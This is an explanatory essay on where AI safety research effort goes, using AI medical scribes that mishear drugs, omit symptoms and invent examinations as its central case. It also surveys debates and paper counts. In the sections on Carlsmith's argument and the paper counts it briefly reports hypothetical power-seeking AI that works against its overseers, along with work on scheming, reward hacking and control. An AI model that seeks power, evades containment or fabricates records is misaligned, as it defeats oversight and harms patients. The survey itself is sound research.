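# Where AI safety research effort goes, and which risks of deployed AI tools it neglects

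## What safety research covers and what a regulated workflow is

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on highly capable models that might pursue goals their developers did not intend (misalignment), help someone do serious damage (misuse) or escape human control. AI ethics research, a related field, studies the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

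AI safety research has no sharp boundaries. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This definition covers how people use a system as well as its technical properties. The paper defines an aligned model separately, as one that tries to do what its developer intends. An aligned model may still fail because it lacks ability, and if the developer has bad intentions, aligning the model could make it more dangerous. Anyone asking whether safety research neglects a risk therefore needs to specify which of these meanings they are using.

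### Four kinds of concern

Toxicity is hateful, abusive or otherwise offensive output. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist material, it began posting racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Bias means systematic, unjustified differences in how a system treats or represents groups of people. For example, *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites research that found speech recognition software transcribed Black patients' speech less accurately than White patients' speech.

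Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The example here has to be hypothetical, such as a model that coaches an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, so researchers rely on tests of what models can do and arguments about what could follow.

Deployment risk arises when a system is in real use, and it comes from the product, its users and its setting as well as the model. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports a case from Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

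These four categories overlap because they are defined in different ways. Toxicity and bias are kinds of bad behaviour, "catastrophic" describes the size of the harm, and "deployment" describes where the problem starts. A paper about a tool that garbles a Black patient's account of her symptoms belongs under both bias and deployment risk, so anyone who assigns each paper to only one category has to choose arbitrarily in such cases.

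### From recording to signed record

A regulated workflow is a sequence of work tasks governed by law or professional duty, such as writing a medical record, filing a court brief or deciding on a loan. The software used for these tasks may not be regulated itself. In July 2026 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decided that tools which only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Doctors who use these tools must still keep accurate records. Suppliers had previously needed device registration to join the approved NHS list, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 of these tools in use, none of them regulated as a device.

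Such a tool is usually called an AI scribe. Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough and mentions as she leaves that she has been losing weight. The scribe records the conversation and transcribes it. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, usually to a template, and some products also attach clinical codes or draft a referral letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve the output before any further action. The approved note then becomes part of the patient's record, and the next doctor will read it as fact.

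Errors can begin in the transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. Any reader would notice those errors, but plausible ones are worse because they are easier to miss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one note, a patient's ibuprofen had become nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

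The summary can also leave out something the patient said, such as the weight loss in this example. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians in a Californian health system graded drafts from their own clinics and found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes. One draft omitted a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, an error rated one step below the most severe. The physicians usually graded from memory some hours after the visit, so the count excludes omissions of anything they had also forgotten.

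The summary can also contain things that never happened. Fox and colleagues tested three scribes, and two of them recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb splint and immediately changes to a wrist brace, but notes from two products record that the splint was applied.

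The doctor then signs the note, perhaps without reading it. Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of them unchanged. Those physicians were not necessarily careless, because a correct draft needs no edits, and the physicians who graded drafts found nothing wrong with about two thirds of them. But editing figures can't distinguish a correct note that was read carefully from a note that was never read. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the province's approved scribes did not require doctors to attest that they had checked the note.

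A single note cannot show whether the supplier has changed the underlying model. Suppliers may do this, so the scribe a clinic tested in spring may run on a different model by autumn. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they studied, so they could only record the date of their sample. NHS England asks organisations to review changes in functionality, but they can do this only if someone tells them about the changes. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* sets a useful standard for a related technology: for any examination, a department should be able to find out which model and version produced the output.

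The other is authorship. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the median physician edit changed 9% of the draft's words, so most of a typical note was the software's wording under a doctor's signature. If the clinic keeps neither the recording nor the draft, nobody can later tell whether a false sentence came from the patient, the doctor or the software. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* reports that no common standard governs how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes, and calls for time-stamped speech with each speaker labelled. NHS England describes liability for false entries as largely uncharted.

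### What a laboratory test would catch

The simplest laboratory test gives the model a stored transcript and compares its note with what people said. It would expose the invented examination and, less reliably, the missing weight loss. Fox and colleagues had an AI model list suspected errors and drop the ones it rated unimportant, more than half of the list, and then had AI reviewers try to refute the rest. The reviewers upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications that reached them and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An invented fact is either in the transcript or it isn't, whereas calling something an omission takes a judgement about what belonged in the note. Standards matter a great deal here: on the same sample of notes, the share with at least one confirmed failure ran from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the review was. (The lead author works at Composo, an AI evaluation company,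 and the team published its prompts and verdicts.)

A test that starts from a clean transcript cannot detect misheard speech. Testers have to play audio to the whole product, as Ontario's procurement agency arranged with two simulated consultations. Of the 20 products it later approved, 9 invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. These errors didn't prevent approval because accuracy counted for 4% of the marks and had no minimum score.

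Tests of this kind don't measure what happens when a clinician reviews and signs a draft. Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught. A simulated clinic could partly measure this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the doctors find, although doctors who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they do at the end of a long day. The tests also miss the effects of silent updates, because a result holds only for the version tested. A model's score can't reveal the absence of an authorship trail either, because that depends on how records are kept.

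Checks during use can catch some of the rest. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in twenty before looking at the draft, which reveals omissions and gradual drift. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that doctors accept unedited, as an early sign that they have stopped checking. This is post-deployment research, which studies systems in use, while pre-deployment research studies a model before or apart from its use.

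### How the research streams formed

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety stream to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned that worry into five problems that engineers could work on. A system may cause damage as a side effect of its task. It may score well without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). People may be unable to check enough of its work (scalable oversight). It may do harm while trying things out. Finally, it may meet conditions unlike those it was trained in. The paper used a cleaning robot as its example, but the last problem also applies to an AI scribe in a noisy clinic.

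The ethics stream grew out of social science, critical theory and applied ethics, and began by studying systems that were already making decisions about people. It gained regular venues in 2018, when a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT) and another on AI, ethics and society first met. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to institutions whose old inequities the system reproduces at scale.

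Governments adopted the word "safety" in discussing AI in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That year, prominent researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Developers began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that name the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

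Scribes came into wide use through hospitals, which bought them to save doctors' time, rather than through either stream. The people who first examined their errors were mostly clinicians and health informatics researchers.

### Measuring effort

That last fact is a problem for anyone who measures research effort by counting papers, which is the most common method. Roytburg and Miller collected theirs from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. The pilot by Taylor and colleagues appeared in the medical literature, so a count like this would miss it whatever keywords were used. Paper counts also leave out research that companies don't publish, and they count a workshop note the same as a three-year trial.

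Citations correct for that a little, since they show which work other researchers took up. But they arrive late, they favour large fields, and a citation may be a rebuttal. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead, because they considered citations a noisy sign of how a community receives a work.

Counting researchers measures effort more directly, but someone must decide who qualifies. A hospital's clinical safety officer may spend all week on AI scribe errors and not appear in any survey of AI safety researchers. Funding can be compared across fields, and grants are often public. But most company budgets are not public, and the money for one large interpretability experiment (a study of a model's inner workings) might pay for years of record audits.

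Computing power is the measure of research effort most likely to mislead. The error search by Fox and colleagues cost about $530 in model calls for 565 notes, and the slow part was playing consultations to the products in real time. The study would look negligible next to a single training run if effort were measured by computing power.

### Three senses of neglect

Even if research effort could be measured perfectly, "neglected" could mean three things. A risk may get little research in absolute terms, little research relative to the harm at stake, or little protection from anyone else, including the makers, employers, insurers and regulators who work on the risk without calling it research. The invented figures below cover three risks, with effort in person-years per year and harm in arbitrary units.

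| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected yearly harm | 10 | 400 | 500 |
| Protective work by others | 50 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Research per unit of harm | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Others' work per unit of harm | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |

The table supports three different answers to which risk is most neglected, depending on the measure. In absolute terms it is A, with 10 person-years of research. Relative to harm, B is the most neglected and A the least. Measured by what others already do, C is the most neglected by a wide margin and B the least, because 4,000 people outside research already work on B.

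The harm row is the least certain. For catastrophic risks, expected harm is a small, disputed probability multiplied by an enormous loss. If C's expected harm is 50 instead of 500, C gets 2.0 units of research per unit of harm, which makes it the least neglected of the three by that measure. Others would still provide the least protection against it.

For scribes, the difficult row is the one for other people's work. The MHRA's decision assumes that a clinician reviews the draft. If doctors check each draft before signing it, thousands of them are working on this risk every day, and it is hardly neglected in the third sense. But if many of them sign without reading, most of that protection is missing.

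## Four views of where the effort should go

A researcher who studies whether doctors read an AI scribe's notes before signing them can't spend the same time studying whether a model could help someone make a weapon. People who care about AI's dangers disagree about which problems should come first. Some would start with products already in use, some with the injustices AI already causes for marginalised people, some with catastrophe, and some with the problems that safety and ethics researchers have in common. Few argue that their priority should be the only one, so the dispute is mostly about where the next researcher or grant should go.

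### Deployed products first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the causal part of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that a new capability has little effect on society until a company builds it into a product, people adopt the product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to intervene. In a restatement later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that effort should go mainly to the deployment stage, because benefits and risks become real there.

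Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how a model is used. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital records software company. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The validation data included this information, but a hospital wouldn't have it yet when it needed an early warning. Testers of generative AI have missed simpler problems. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

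The rest of the case concerns who can see such failures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also start from the point that a model behaves differently in use, because its output varies with the prompt, the setting and the software around it. A developer's own chatbot may have filters that are missing when another firm builds a product on the same model, and there is little or no published research on how well such firms replace them.

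They then argue that this gap won't close by itself. The developer holds the conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test scores, but could lose money and reputation by publishing bad news. Outsiders who would gladly publish it can't get the data. By their count, only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and commercial risks. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and one of the paper's authors, has also warmly endorsed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

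Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies' reports on the misuse of their products don't count against the claim about incentives, because the reports deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore harm from the companies' own pursuit of profit. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that people had used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. A company can report misuse by outsiders more comfortably than it can report that its own product is too hard for teenagers to put down. Allegations of that kind against the chatbot company Character.AI came out in lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to usage data, probably with some legal protection for companies that provide it.

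The most developed objection comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within about ten years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that adoption is slow, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having arranged it. Taken alone, this somewhat strengthens the case for studying deployed tools, because tools adopted this way bypass the checks hospitals make before buying. A more damaging objection is that AI companies can use a new model for AI research as soon as they have it. If that produces a system far more capable than people, the decisive events may take place before any hospital or court has bought it.

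Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't have this result, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system and a better technical design can't remove them. These obstacles include experiments that need human subjects and institutions that have to change.

They concede more on misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), grants that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model the attacker used, such as better software patching and stricter screening of orders for synthetic biology. They argue that restricting the models themselves would delay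 attackers by a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They also admit the US government's record on resilience is poor.

This argument supports resilience better than it supports putting hospital and court software first. The claim that harm arises in use can still hold despite the AI Futures Project's objection, because a company that runs a model on its own research is using it. But the claim then covers a laboratory's internal agents as well as a clinic's AI scribe, so it gives no reason to prioritise either. The best available reason to start with the clinic is the data problem that Strauss and colleagues describe.

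### Present injustice first

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) begins with harms that researchers have already documented. Face analysis software makes more errors on some groups than on others, a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care, and language models show racial prejudice in how they respond to dialect. Silva and Oduro ask why the field calls these harms "bias" and reserves "catastrophe" for other things. They don't think severity explains the distinction, because racism in health care, hiring and policing has been catastrophic for the people who live with it. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as though he were all of humanity. On this reading, the people who define catastrophe also decide whose losses get priority.

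The definition has practical effects through developers' frontier safety frameworks. Most of these name chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set a threshold for each at which the company must act. Few frameworks have a threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro name two partial exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere. Developers then build tests for the dangers that have thresholds, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. When Silva and Oduro counted conference papers, they found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract.

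*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) examines the motives behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Gebru also told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, an image she considers part of an effort to hide the industry's poorly paid workers.

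Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test a sepsis alarm against a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for a machine meant to do everything. AI scribes show that a defined task makes it possible to set a standard, but that someone still has to enforce it. The scribes' task is narrow enough that Ontario could test them, yet the province approved products despite serious errors.

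The claim that talk of extinction pushes present harms aside rests partly on statements by prominent people. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that the other issues will cease to matter once everyone is extinct. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Tegmark's reasoning would hold at any probability of extinction, however small, so someone who followed it consistently would never address surveillance.

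The obvious weakness of the argument is its use of history, because an idea with an ugly history can still be correct. If a model can help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, it can do so whatever its makers believe about intelligence, and the victims would include the communities that Silva and Oduro write about. The worry about extinction also does not depend on caring mainly about the far future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) chose 2070 as his horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

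Defenders can fairly answer that the history explains why a field chose to study certain dangers, not whether those dangers are real. But Gebru and Torres's best argument hardly needs the history. A reader can reject everything they say about eugenics, accept that engineered pathogens are a serious danger, and still ask why a company's framework has a threshold for one kind of harm and none for the other. "Deferral" implies that work on pathogens caused this gap, though, and the argument about thresholds doesn't establish that.

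### Catastrophe first

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. It concerns one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that pursue power and then lose control of them. He breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability below is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
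| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
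| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, and halving any one of them halves the result. Carlsmith called his estimate subjective and highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

People who hold this view don't need a confident forecast, as some rough arithmetic shows. If a disaster would kill 8 billion people or take away any say over their future, a 5% chance of it means an expected 400 million people affected. Spread over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, that is about 8 million a year. If Carlsmith's estimate is a hundred times too high, the figure is still about 80,000 a year, not counting anyone not yet born.

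Losing control of AI could also be irreversible, whereas a hospital can stop using a faulty scribe and correct at least some of the records. Carlsmith compares losing control with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. A capable system with its own objectives might work against the people trying to contain it. The AI Futures Project argues that preparation therefore has to begin before the evidence is conclusive. It recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about, because nobody had shown that the new coronavirus would spread as well outside China.

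None of this yet makes preventing catastrophe the first priority. Carlsmith says he doesn't address which interventions could lower the risk, or how they compare with work on other problems. To rank research topics using his report, someone would also have to argue that the problem is tractable and that other people aren't already dealing with it.

The argument for tractability is less developed. The AI Futures Project thinks that methods for controlling AI systems of roughly human ability could buy time to find better ones. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay by a staff member at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, is less optimistic. According to the essay, people in AI safety usually think that researchers have worked on misalignment for years without being sure how to solve it. That could be a reason to add researchers, but it is also some evidence that adding them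 doesn't help much.

The same essay describes the usual thinking about everyday failures, which is that malfunctions "will largely resolve themselves" as AI systems become more competent, and that society already has many tools for dealing with them. (The writer objects that this way of dividing up the risks overlooks extreme concentrations of power and the loss of people's economic leverage.) The reasoning about existing tools is easy to fill in. A lawyer who cites invented cases has to answer to the judge, a lender whose model discriminates may be sued, and a clinic can cancel its subscription to a bad AI scribe. Nobody can sue after an extinction, and a company that runs a small risk of causing one would bear only a small fraction of the loss. Courts and markets therefore give the least protection where the stakes are highest, so research should go there.

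Even Narayanan and Kapoor support part of this. They describe "extremely strong" safety limits on high-stakes uses of AI, often imposed by regulators, such as American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. They use this point to argue that AI spreads slowly in such fields, but it also supports leaving those fields to their regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities assigned to AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither basis and vary by orders of magnitude between forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of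 hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. People still prepare for nuclear war, and being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

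The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it shows only that catastrophic risk deserves serious work, not most of the work. To show that catastrophe should come first, we would need to know how much an extra researcher reduces the risk, and Carlsmith's six numbers don't include that.

The premise about everyday failures also looks weaker than it did when Carlsmith wrote. Since then, the MHRA's decision on scribes has left the doctor who signs the note as the main safeguard. A more competent model will mishear fewer drug names, but that won't ensure that the clinic gets a version number or that the recording is kept.

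### Shared problems first

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) say that safety and ethics researchers compete for attention and money while often working on the same problems without learning from each other. They propose "critical bridging", in which the two fields work on those problems together and are explicit about their remaining disagreements. The alternatives they describe are attacking the other side, ignoring it, or attending the same conferences without addressing its arguments. They found that about 95% of the papers they examined ignored the other side.

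Their argument depends on the two fields overlapping, and they give several examples. Both fields worry that nobody can explain what an AI system is doing. Ethics researchers ask whether people get an explanation they can act on when an automated system refuses them something, while safety researchers study the model's internal mechanisms to monitor and control it. Both worry about inflated test scores, which can occur when test questions leak into the training data or the metric doesn't suit the ability being tested. Both study what happens when conditions change after training. Safety researchers tend to measure the overall loss of performance, and ethics researchers ask whether some groups lose more than others. For an AI scribe, one experiment could measure both, with a tester playing consultations in a range of accents over clinic noise and comparing the notes.

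The most interesting overlap concerns human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences. Ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are, and whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Without both, a team might train a model toward the wrong target or have no way to build its conclusions into a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that keeping the fields apart leads each to reinvent what the other already has, and leaves some problems unaddressed because they belong fully to neither.

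They raise some of the objections themselves, writing that merging the two communities, or their worldviews, may be neither feasible nor desirable. The fields have different funders and priorities, and forcing them together could weaken lines of research that do better apart. The two fields can also use the same word with different aims. For ethics researchers, "governance" is mainly a way to assign liability and hold someone accountable, whereas safety researchers are more concerned with keeping a system technically robust throughout its life. Critics in the tradition of Gebru and Torres would probably add that the better-funded partner will set the terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see that danger in superficial cooperation, where people may cite the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities.

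They answer that they argue only that the two sides should share problems. They leave open whether the communities and worldviews can be joined, and accept that confrontation or separate work will sometimes be better. For real disagreements between the two sides, they suggest structured debates and joint red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures).

This narrow form of the proposal is hard to object to, but it leaves more undecided, because many problems belong mostly to one field. For example, ethics researchers study the treatment of the workers who label training data, and safety researchers study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A rule that favours shared problems doesn't help decide how much effort should go to either of these.

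The proposal also leaves out a third group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their ethics papers from two conferences and their safety papers from an existing collection, known laboratories and individual researchers. The clinicians and health informatics researchers who found most of the scribe errors belong to neither the ethics nor the safety group, so even a successful effort to connect the two could fail to reach them.

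### Where the views really part

The camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the "normal technology" argument accept transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They don't oppose alignment work, and the AI Futures Project doesn't oppose the monitoring and auditing they favour. Evidence can inform most of the remaining disagreements.

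It is unclear whether deployment risks are unstudied or are being studied in other disciplines. Strauss and colleagues looked at five companies and six universities, and their criticism is strongest against the companies that hold the data. If doctors, lawyers and auditors are publishing good studies of the same tools elsewhere, the total amount of research may be adequate, but researchers still lack access to usage logs. If those studies are few or poor, there is a gap in the research as a whole. The catastrophe view is compatible with either answer, as long as somebody is dealing with everyday failures.

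That view depends more on whether existing rules cover those failures. A law may cover a tool but go unenforced, and people may use a tool in ways lawmakers never anticipated. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind products that a regulator approves and a hospital buys. The doctors in the study cited by the AI Futures Project were typing questions into a general chatbot, and supervision of medical devices does little about that. Both descriptions can be accurate, since they concern different tools, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how much work is left. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, and a review of their essay in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

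The charge of deferral assumes that attention to one risk takes attention from another. The charge is fair if a donor who pays for research on AI takeover would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software, but not if that donor would otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention. Journalists' attention, legislators' time and the supply of trained researchers could each work differently from donors' money. Silva and Oduro observe that safety has grown faster than ethics, but this could happen whether or not safety takes resources from ethics.

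The views also make different assumptions about whether research on frontier models helps deployed tools. If it does, part of the conflict disappears, because a grant for alignment would also help improve scribes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credit alignment with making language models less harmful, less biased and commercially usable. But the fault in Epic's sepsis tool was the choice of an input, which research on power-seeking probably would not have caught. The answer probably varies with the kind of failure. Training methods and interpretability might reduce invented facts, but they would do little about who keeps the recording or whether the doctor reads the note.

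The last disagreement is over how to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against recorded harm. Both are hard to measure. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe more than doubled in about a year, and records of present harm leave out everyone who never learned that an algorithm had turned them down. Better evidence could narrow both ranges, but it couldn't settle whether a small chance of losing everything should outrank a certain, smaller injury to people who are already badly off. Tegmark would still disagree with Silva and Oduro about that even if they all had the same data.

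## Which topics published safety research covers

All four views depend on assumptions about what researchers already study, which are easiest to check against published papers. Most counts use conference papers, because computer scientists publish much of their main work at conferences rather than in journals. The best-known machine learning conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

### Two counts of conference papers

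One count covers all 55,794 papers that these three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Safety's share grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The count uses a narrow definition of safety, so it classifies papers on fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explanation separately.

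Four topics make up 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended), adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and red-teaming. Control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned) has nine papers in eight years.

Silva and Oduro counted papers to test their argument about whose harms the field treats as catastrophic. They started with 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from the same three conferences plus AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. They also used DeepSeek models, but in two stages. The first model sorted papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, and labelled doubtful cases as safety or ethics so that the second model would check them. The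 second model rated how central that concern was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was minor. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook ethics in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers. Classifying borderline papers differently could reverse that 69-paper lead. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, however, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836, a gap that misclassification is much less likely to explain.

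Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of these safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about control, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or scheming (a model deceiving people in pursuit of its own aims).

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each abstract mentioned. Almost all the safety papers (93.8%) relied on automated metrics. Only 0.8% (about 17 papers) used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% (about 9 papers) used audits. Ethics papers used both more often, at just under 5% for each. These figures would miss a paper that used deployment data without saying so in its abstract.

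### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another developer, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models' decisions matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether its safety or ethics concern was central enough to keep it at the second.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass that test, so two models that passed papers at random, each at its usual rate, would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

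kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for the first stage.

One of the two researchers then judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of them. At the first stage, the researcher agreed with the labels in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the study had kept papers that the researcher would have dropped, such as papers about "bias" in the statistical sense. The second stage is supposed to remove these. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, though both could be wrong.

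The figure of 28 papers is less reliable than the larger figures. Silva and Oduro report 85% agreement on topics, but only at the level of broad groups. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk are in the same group as safeguards and general tests for harmful output, so this check wouldn't detect a paper on dangerous capabilities that a model had misfiled under general harm tests.

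### Why one count gives 4% and the other 1.3%

The same four topics make up 4.3% of safety papers in the three-conference count, more than three times the share Silva and Oduro found. The table shows where the two counts differ.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
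| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| All other topics | 166 (7.1%) | 209 (9.6%) |
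| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The four catastrophic topics total 101 papers in the first column and 28 in the second. The column totals are similar, so nearly all of the difference in percentages comes from those 73 extra papers.

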